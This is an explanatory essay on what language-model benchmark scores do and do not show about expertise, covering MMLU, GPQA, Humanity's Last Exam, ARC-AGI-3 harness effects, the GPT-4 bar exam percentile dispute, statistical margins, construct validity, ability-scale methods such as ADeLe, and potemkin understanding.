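# Whether benchmark performance shows that language models have reliable expertise

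## What does a benchmark score record, and what would reliable expertise require?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. Developers usually release a new model with its benchmark scores, and many of those scores are now near or above those of human specialists on the same questions. Newspapers, buyers and sometimes the developers then treat the scores as proof that the model knows medicine, law or chemistry, but the scores support only the first of several steps in that inference.

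### How a benchmark turns answers into a number

A benchmark is a set of items, each a single question or task. Its makers decide in advance what counts as a correct response to each item. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, with one letter per item. Essays and longer pieces of work need a rubric, a list of points for a grader to look for, and the grader may be a person or another language model. A program sends the items to the model, and each reply is scored against the key or rubric, usually as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The headline score is the average of those results.

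An average score hides which questions a model answered correctly and how much its accuracy varies by subject. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page about a well-known benchmark, shows individual results in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each of 1,792 items. Two rows can have the same average but quite different patterns of right and wrong answers. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analysed 4,272 models from an archived public leaderboard on 56 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In high school mathematics and abstract algebra, the models' mean accuracy fell below 50% on most items. The subjects ranged from 91 to 1,534 items, so the largest counts about seventeen times as much as the smallest in a plain average over items. Giving each subject equal weight could produce a different score from the same answers.

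A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each item. Many question-and-answer benchmarks allow one, and the resulting score, pass@1, estimates the chance of success on a single attempt. In programming and mathematics, researchers sometimes allow several attempts and count the item as solved if any of them works. This score is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, and it is never lower than pass@1. A model that solves an item half the time has a pass@1 of 50% on it and, if the attempts are independent, a pass@5 of about 97%.

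### MMLU, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the licensing exams

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the best models now score above 90% on MMLU.

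GPQA is harder and much smaller. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answer. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions that they later judged faulty. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, and later models have scored substantially higher.

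The experts' 65% on GPQA is for the full set, while Diamond was built from questions that experts got right, so a model's Diamond score is not directly comparable with the 65%. Also, a model that picks letters at random will get about a quarter of the items right. If GPT-4 could answer some questions and picked at random on the rest, a score of 39% would mean that it could answer about 19% of the questions.

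The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam as a harder test after models had caught up with earlier benchmarks. It has 2,500 questions at the edge of academic knowledge, some with images and all with definite answers. The leading models did badly when it launched in January 2025. A year later, an article from the University of Sydney (2026) put the best score at 38.3%, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with GPT-5 second at 25.3%. Those models are now several releases old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of December 2026 would score.

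Unlike all of these, licensing exams were written for people. Lawyers qualify to practice by passing the bar exam, and doctors by passing the medical licensing exam, which is why a model passing one attracts more news coverage than a gain of a few points on MMLU.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its maximum that it can hardly rank them. *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the saturation of MMLU as the reason for building a harder test. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, uses the word "saturates" for a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Saturation describes a test relative to the models of a given year, and it doesn't show how much of the subject those models have mastered.

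### One model, two scores

Whoever tests a model must decide how to phrase the request, how long the model may reason, what it may look up and what it can remember between steps. These choices are fairly small for MMLU, which usually puts five solved examples from the same subject before each question. Even so, *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, explains that developers ran the test differently enough that a project named HELM set out to standardise it, with the same prompts for every model and all raw answers open to inspection.

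When the task takes many steps, the choices can matter more than the difference between two models. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and even the goal by acting. The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with a human baseline, rather than the percentage of answers it gets right. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

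In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100% and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported both figures along with those of two competitors. ARC Prize had published a similar pair for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September.

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
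| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory between requests and the handling of long conversations. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long. Claude Fable 5.2 scores almost eleven points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, so a buyer who saw only the 100% score would rank the two models in the wrong order for that harness.

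OpenAI had worked out the reason for such gaps a few months earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again at each move. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

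ARC Prize answered, as The Decoder reported, that using one set-up without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. It has since decided to publish two kinds of score. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation uses one to compare models under the same plain interface and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. This distinction seems right. Customers of OpenAI's own products will usually get performance closer to the second score. But both scores depend on more than the model and its interface. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers requested. ARC Prize also warned that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

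### The bar exam claim of 2023

The problem with GPT-4's bar exam result was what people compared the score with. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had placed "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, a claim that Tech Brew (2024) and many other outlets repeated. A study led by the law professor Daniel Martin Katz had put the model's score on the Uniform Bar Exam at 297 out of 400. According to Fast Company Middle East, pass marks range from 260 to 272 depending on the state, so GPT-4's score would have been a pass everywhere that uses the exam.

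GPT-4's top 10% ranking depended on which human candidates its score of 297 was compared with. The estimate near the 90th percentile used people who had sat the exam in Illinois in February. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, pointed out that many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and that they score well below candidates in general. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 ranked at roughly the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that among first-time candidates it ranked at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Its rank was lower still among those who passed. He argued that passers are the fair comparison if the claim is about lawyers, as Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported.

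According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Martínez also doubted the score of 297 itself, but his point about the February candidates does not depend on those doubts. The model's percentile fell by more than twenty points for the same answers, because a percentile depends as much on the comparison group as on the candidate.

GPT-4 is long superseded, and developers no longer feature licensing exams prominently when they present new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of them is a licensing exam. Presumably a test that a 2023 model could pass now does little to distinguish 2026 models from one another. MMLU still includes questions like those on licensing exams, and the leading models score above 90% on MMLU.

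### What 90% on 1,000 items supports

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 medical questions correctly. It would probably have scored a little higher or lower on a different 1,000 questions from the same source. The usual estimate of this variation is the standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the conventional 95% margin of 1.9 percentage points either way, a range of 88.1% to 91.9%.

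Smaller tests have wider margins. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a score of 90% has a margin of about 4.2 points, and a two-point lead amounts to about four questions. Single subjects within MMLU often have even fewer questions. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), a study of how sensitive leaderboards are to small changes, lists 265 test questions in clinical knowledge and 100 in college chemistry, which give margins of 3.6 and 5.9 points at a score of 90%.

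This arithmetic assumes that the items are independent draws from a larger pool, and it supports conclusions only about that pool. For MMLU the pool is something like "questions that students could find free online", and for Diamond it is "questions that experts get right and clever outsiders get wrong". Adding items shrinks the margin without widening the pool. MMLU's full test set has 14,079 questions, enough to reduce the margin at a score of 90% to half a point, but its size doesn't make it more representative of the questions that come up on a hospital ward.

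### From the score to reliable expertise

A working definition of reliable expertise might be high accuracy across a domain, including its unusual cases, that holds over repeated use and different wordings, with some indication of when an answer may be wrong. The definition can't set a single accuracy threshold, because an error rate that is tolerable for trivia would be alarming for drug doses. Nor should it require perfection, since the GPQA experts missed about a third of the questions in their own fields.

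Reliability here means how consistently a model is right across the runs, wordings and cases it encounters in use. In psychometrics, the science of mental testing, reliability instead means whether a test would give the same candidate a similar score on another occasion or with a different set of comparable questions. "Measurement consistency" is a less confusing name for that. An exam can have excellent measurement consistency even when the model taking it is unreliable, for example if the model scores 60% every time.

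Suppose a clinic wants to rely on the model that answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The clinic needs that accuracy to hold across all the medicine it practises, including rare diseases and patients with incomplete records. Whether the accuracy holds depends partly on construct validity, meaning how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of clinical reasoning. Contamination, the presence of test questions in the model's training text, could undermine even the more modest claim that the score predicts accuracy on new questions from the same pool.

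The clinic's staff will also phrase questions in their own way, such as in a nurse's shorthand, whereas the score came from one wording per item, usually a tidy one with all the relevant facts. A single run of the benchmark also cannot distinguish between two kinds of model that average 90% on 1,000 questions. One always gets the same 900 right and misses the other 100, while the other has roughly a 90% chance of getting any question right each time it is asked. Asking again would expose many of the second model's mistakes but none of the first's.

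It would help a great deal if the model gave some warning on the 100 questions it gets wrong. Plain right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for this, because "I don't know" scores zero, just like a confident mistake. Some benchmarks separately measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported that the leading models of the time had poor calibration as well as low accuracy.

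Finally, good results in the clinic depend on the person using the model as well as the model itself. The benchmark program supplied the complete question and checked the reply against a key, but in the clinic a person decides what to ask, what to leave out and whether to believe the reply, with no key to check it against. The 1,000 items provide no evidence about that person. Philosophers dispute whether a model that met all these requirements would count as an expert, but the clinic could find it very useful while that question remains unsettled.

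## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for?

A clinic that relies on a 90% score on a medical benchmark wants a model that can reason clinically, but the benchmark recorded only the model's answers to medical questions. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and personality, which they can't measure directly. They call such a quality a construct and infer it from how people respond to questions or tasks.

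### What makes a test valid

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity for cases where researchers have no better measure to check a test against. In 1989 Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test itself. The same licensing exam could then be good evidence that a model can recall drug interactions and poor evidence that it can manage a ward. Michael Kane's 2013 account is the easiest to apply. Researchers write out every step from the score to the conclusion and look hardest at the most doubtful ones. For the clinic, the steps run from 900 right answers to similar accuracy on similar questions, then to medical knowledge, and finally to sound judgement about patients. The potemkin argument, that a model can pass a human exam without human understanding, is an objection to the step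 to medical knowledge.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into the phenomenon its makers want to measure, the task they chose to represent it, and the metric they use for scoring. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems and give a short answer, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. Someone who reads a GSM8K score as a measure of reasoning is relying on those choices.

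A benchmark has content validity if its items cover every important part of the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American competition. Students take AIME without calculators, so its examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers, a task on which language models have performed poorly.

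Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of other constructs. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates both with mathematics. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other. But if MATH scores tracked history trivia scores as closely as they tracked FrontierMath scores, they would be evidence of general skill at benchmarks rather than a separate mathematical ability.

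Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance outside the test. A medical benchmark has it if models with higher scores also do better with real patients or their records. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) object that researchers build medical benchmarks from licensing exam questions more or less arbitrarily, then claim that models reason like physicians. They checked several popular benchmarks against real clinical data and reported significant gaps in construct validity. They call these experiments a proof of concept, so the result is more useful as a reason to check other benchmarks than as an estimate of how misleading they are. A randomized trial of medical chatbots has since tested the link between exam scores and useful advice more rigorously.

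### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Alaa and colleagues want benchmark makers to supply this kind of evidence routinely. To find out how often they do, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dating from 2018 to 2024. They searched these by keyword for language model benchmarks, which left 2,189 papers, then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove irrelevant ones, which left 522. A group of 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

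For each paper, an expert in the relevant area filled in a questionnaire on what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, where they got the items, how they scored the answers and what they claimed. A second reviewer sorted the responses into fixed categories. Two people did the whole review for a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages below may therefore be off by a few points, especially where the reviewers had to use judgement.

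About 22% of the papers never defined the ability they meant to measure. The rest did, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example. So only about 41% of the papers had a definition most researchers would accept. It is hard to judge whether a test covers all of an ability when its makers haven't defined the ability.

Benchmark makers often chose items because they were easy to obtain. In 12.3% of the papers they used only readily accessible data, and in another 27.0% they used some. (The review's recommendations give 27.0% as the total, so the true figure is between 27% and 39%.) About 43% took at least part of their data from earlier benchmarks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% estimated uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results, although the calculation takes one line. Readers of the other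 84% had to guess whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered some argument that their benchmark was valid. That count is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want. But a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has defended it. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released outside conferences and anything after 2024, such as Humanity's Last Exam.

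Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics problems. A GSM8K score is much weaker evidence of "logical reasoning" in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model that misreads a sentence gets the same zero as one that can't work out the steps.

### Estimating one ability from many scores

Every benchmark has quirks, such as a strict answer format or a few wrong answers in the key. Combining several benchmarks should cancel out some of these quirks, just as a long questionnaire measures personality better than a single question. But nobody tests every model on every benchmark, so plain averages would compare scores from different sets of tests.

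Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula for the score of a given model on a given benchmark is:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point and is gentler for benchmarks that mix easy and hard items. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units above should score 98%. The first extra unit adds 38 points and the second only 10, which is why benchmarks saturate.

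Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a standard fitting procedure to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. Only distances on the resulting scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves each prediction unchanged. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

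The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to its current description. There are separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As with IQ, a rise from 130 to 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability.

The combined number seems to predict better than most of the benchmarks that go into it. Ho and colleagues compared it with "time horizons", which the evaluator METR calculates from how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. The combined number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% among the 18 benchmarks with enough data. This is encouraging, but time horizons also come from a set of test tasks, so the comparison shows that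 the combined number can predict results on other tests.

Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a single number could represent everything a model can do, then looked for cases where this assumption fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the formula predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index score even if it is very capable in its field, so a hospital choosing a model trained for radiology would learn little from its general ranking.

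### Is the ability just the model's size?

Psychologists usually model several abilities at once. In their standard factor model, x = Lf + e, x is the list of one test-taker's scores and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, or factors. L is a table of weights that shows how much each test depends on each ability, and e is the error specific to each test. Researchers can then use the weights to check convergent and discriminant validity. Two mathematics benchmarks should both have large weights on the same factor, and a history quiz should have a small weight on it.

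Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, thinks this method gives misleading results when researchers apply it unchanged to language models. Larger models, which have more adjustable numbers inside them, do better at nearly everything. The factor analysis doesn't account for size, so it tends to find one dominant "ability" that largely reflects size.

Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict performance from a model's size or the amount of computing used to train it. A recent variant replaces size with a few summary numbers from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation among models. But principal component analysis has no error term, so it treats a benchmark's formatting quirks as part of the models' ability. Its first component is also closely correlated with model size.

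Kearns addresses this with a combined model in which size influences the hidden abilities and the abilities determine the scores, with room for error and an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. He fitted it to the results of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles. The plain factor model attributed 72% of the shared variation to one factor. The combined model found three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of it. The largest mattered most for simple tasks such as counting objects, the second for tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the third for tracking objects through a series of swaps.

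These three factors look much more like abilities than one giant factor does. However, Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size, and it divided the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three factors in the combined model also still correlate with size. Adding size improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, but the fit itself got slightly worse.

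Kearns then hid one task at a time and tried to predict the models' scores on it. The combined model's average squared error on the strongest fifth of scores was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. It was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks. The improvement over principal components was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the difference between the two averages comes from a single task about the order of events. The combined model is sensible, but its advantage has not been convincingly demonstrated. For now, the more useful result is the warning that a single dominant factor can depend on how the analyst models the data.

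### Rating the questions with ADeLe

All of these estimates also depend on which models and benchmarks are in the table. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which starts with what each question requires. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

The researchers wrote scales for 18 kinds of demand, running from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. Eleven of these demands are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, attention and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Five are areas of knowledge, and two are how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate rating records how easy the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation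 of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

A model then answers the questions, and the researchers calculate its ability on each dimension separately. For natural science, for example, they use only the questions where no other demand is higher than the demand for scientific knowledge. They plot the model's success rate against the demand level, fit an S-shaped curve, and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, had a natural science ability of 4.3. Its average score on the same questions was 62%, but would have dropped below 40% if the test had included many more copies of the hardest ones. Its ability would have stayed at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would have been the same.

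An ability profile consists of eighteen such numbers. Across the 15 models in the study, knowledge depended mainly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and, more surprisingly, at questions about what other people think. The strongest model was OpenAI's o1, which is now about two years old, so the profiles are mostly of historical interest.

The profiles also help explain why people have long disagreed about whether language models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second is far more demanding. People who cite only the first score will reach the opposite conclusion from people who cite only the second.

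The researchers trained a simple classifier for each model to predict from the demand ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

| What the classifier had to predict | Average AUROC |
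|---|---|
| New questions from tasks it had seen | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A method that needs much more computation, retraining a language model to predict success from the text of the question, did just as well on familiar tasks. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and its results dropped sharply on new benchmarks, so the general scales add something. Still, the last row of the table is the closest to the clinic's situation, and an AUROC of 0.75 means that, given a right answer and a wrong one, the classifier rates the wrong one as more likely to be correct one time in four. The decline was also worst for the reasoning models, which most resemble those in use today. Microsoft's article gives the accuracy on new tasks as roughly 88%, but that figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage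 of correct predictions.

The same ratings can be used to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam, which other researchers had used as a test of logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on most of the other dimensions. By contrast, the questions in several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that the tests could hardly detect an improvement.

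In a later article, the ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks measure with what their makers claimed they measure. The article's percentages match the number of dimensions that were both claimed and measured, divided by the number that were claimed, measured or both. SciBench, a test of university science problems, scored highest at 40%. Nine of the 14 scored 0%, including MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations.

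Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) slightly overstates the research when it says that current benchmarks do not measure what they claim to. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as measuring an ability only if its questions cover a good range of demand levels. A set of equally hard logic puzzles could fail that test, even though nobody could solve them without logic. The zeros also depend on how the team translated each maker's claims into its own 18 categories. The ratings do establish that many benchmarks mix several abilities, so a wrong answer seldom reveals which one was missing.

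### The argument from correlated scores

Someone could reply that the benchmarks' names hardly matter. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even on quite different subjects, so perhaps they all measure one general ability and are interchangeable.

The correlations between benchmarks are high. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models, with 1 meaning an identical order and 0 meaning no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. By the standard of discriminant validity, under which tests of different abilities should correlate less strongly than tests of the same ability, this small difference counts against labels such as "mathematics" and "coding". But it is what we would expect if the benchmarks measured a general ability.

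Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and all the benchmarks had positive and fairly similar weights on it. The second component was statistically borderline. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

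The article offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves the whole model. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores. The article treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

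Another reason for caution is that language models got better at almost everything between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI warns that including models with a wide range of release dates pushes up the correlations between benchmarks. Similarly, among children aged four to twelve, the taller ones tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Comparing models of about the same age should reduce this effect. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did so for four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among later models, after those specialising in reasoning had arrived. The drop would fit a shift from general ability to specialisation, but the two groups had only eight and four models, far too few to establish a trend.

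The ADeLe Team raises the more basic objection that factor analysis and related methods can only detect differences between the models in the sample. If every model has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability won't appear as a factor, however much it matters to users.

Correlations across models can't show what any one model can do, mainly because a weakness that all models share equally doesn't affect them. Suppose all models are bad at recognising rare diseases, and each scores 30 points lower on a rare-disease test than it would if it handled those cases as well as common ones. Taking 30 points off every score doesn't change the test's correlation with other medical tests. The best model on the general test would probably still be the best on rare diseases, but it could miss too many of them to be safe. A correlation helps a clinic decide which model to try first, but someone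 has to test that model on rare diseases to find out how often it gets them wrong.

The correlations also don't show whether a model solves legal and chemical problems by the same process or by two separate ones that its developer happened to improve together. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that tests something unusual, with no leaked questions, and checking whether models' general capability predicts their scores. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would count as unusual.

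## Can an exam written for people test a model's understanding?

Examiners routinely infer from 900 right answers that a person has medical knowledge. A licensing exam covers a tiny fraction of medicine, but examiners assume that a candidate who passes could have answered most of the questions left out. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* points out that exam results can misrepresent even a human student's knowledge. Still, the inference works well enough for people that whole professions rely on it. Whether it also works for language models depends on why it works for people.

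### Why a few questions can be enough

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why an exam can test a person's understanding with only a few questions. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways, and each misunderstanding leads to a regular pattern of mistakes. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can catch the error with one poem.

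Formally, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold, including f\*. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*. In other words, anyone who misunderstands the concept will get at least one item in S wrong.

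The paper defines a haiku as three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand this rule in only three ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, some accept any three-line poem, and some think a 5-7-5 poem counts only if it is about nature. Two poems are then enough to test whether someone knows the correct rule.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about a traffic jam | 4-4-4 poem about snow |
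|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | haiku | not a haiku |
| 5-8-5 | not a haiku | not a haiku |
| Any three lines | haiku | haiku |
| 5-7-5 and about nature | not a haiku | not a haiku |

Only the correct rule gives the answers in the top row. People who accept any three lines would pass if the set had the traffic poem alone, and the other two groups would pass if it had the snow poem alone, so the set needs both.

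Every wrong interpretation differs from f\* on at least one text, so an examiner can rule out m wrong interpretations with at most m items. A short exam can therefore work when there are few possible misunderstandings. If a candidate could hold any interpretation, the examiner would have to test every text in X.

Suppose a model applies the 5-7-5 rule but miscounts the syllables of words borrowed from French. It judges both poems correctly but rejects a valid haiku about a ballet. No person misunderstands haikus in this way, so no examiner would think to include the ballet poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. The model's judgments match f\* on every text in a keystone set but differ from it elsewhere, and each text where they differ is a potemkin.

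### Do models have to misunderstand as people do?

Let F_l be the set of interpretations open to language models. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are a valid test of models if F_l equals F_h. This is correct, since a model that got all of S right would then hold an interpretation from F_h, and f\* is the only one of those that fits. But their abstract also claims that exams for people are valid tests of models *only* if models misunderstand concepts the way people do. That doesn't follow. Suppose the one wrong interpretation open to models were the exact reverse of the right one, which accepts every poem except haikus. No person misunderstands haikus this way, but the exam would still be a valid test, because any single poem would expose the error.

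It is enough to meet a weaker condition, that no wrong interpretation in F_l agrees with f\* on every item in S. Models can then misunderstand in ways people don't, as long as each misunderstanding causes at least one mistake on the exam. If models had to misunderstand as people do, a single inhuman misunderstanding would disqualify every exam written for people. The weaker condition rules out only the exams on which it causes no mistake, and an examiner who knows about the trouble with French words can add the ballet poem.

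It is hard to know which questions to add. Teachers have had centuries to learn the mistakes people usually make, but nobody has a comparable list for language models, whose mistakes can change with a new release. The theorem therefore leaves open the empirical question of how often models that pass an apparent keystone go on to get the concept wrong.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used the definition of a concept as its keystone because we trust that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept. The researchers themselves graded the definitions and found 94.2% correct.

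The models then had to use the concepts. In the classifying task, they judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generating task, they produced an instance under extra constraints, such as a slant rhyme on a given theme that included a given word. In the editing task, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on these tasks, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly.

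| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The classifying rate is double the actual error rate because a model that guesses between "yes" and "no" is wrong half the time, and the researchers wanted 1 to stand for chance. They did not double the other two. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains with some justice that the doubling makes the results harder to read, but then halves all three columns and so reports only half the true error for generating and editing. (The conference version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* adds to the confusion by printing an overall classifying rate of 0.44, although the seven models in its own table average 0.55.)

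GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it gave "soft" as a rhyme for "out". When asked separately, it seemed to recognise that the two words don't rhyme.

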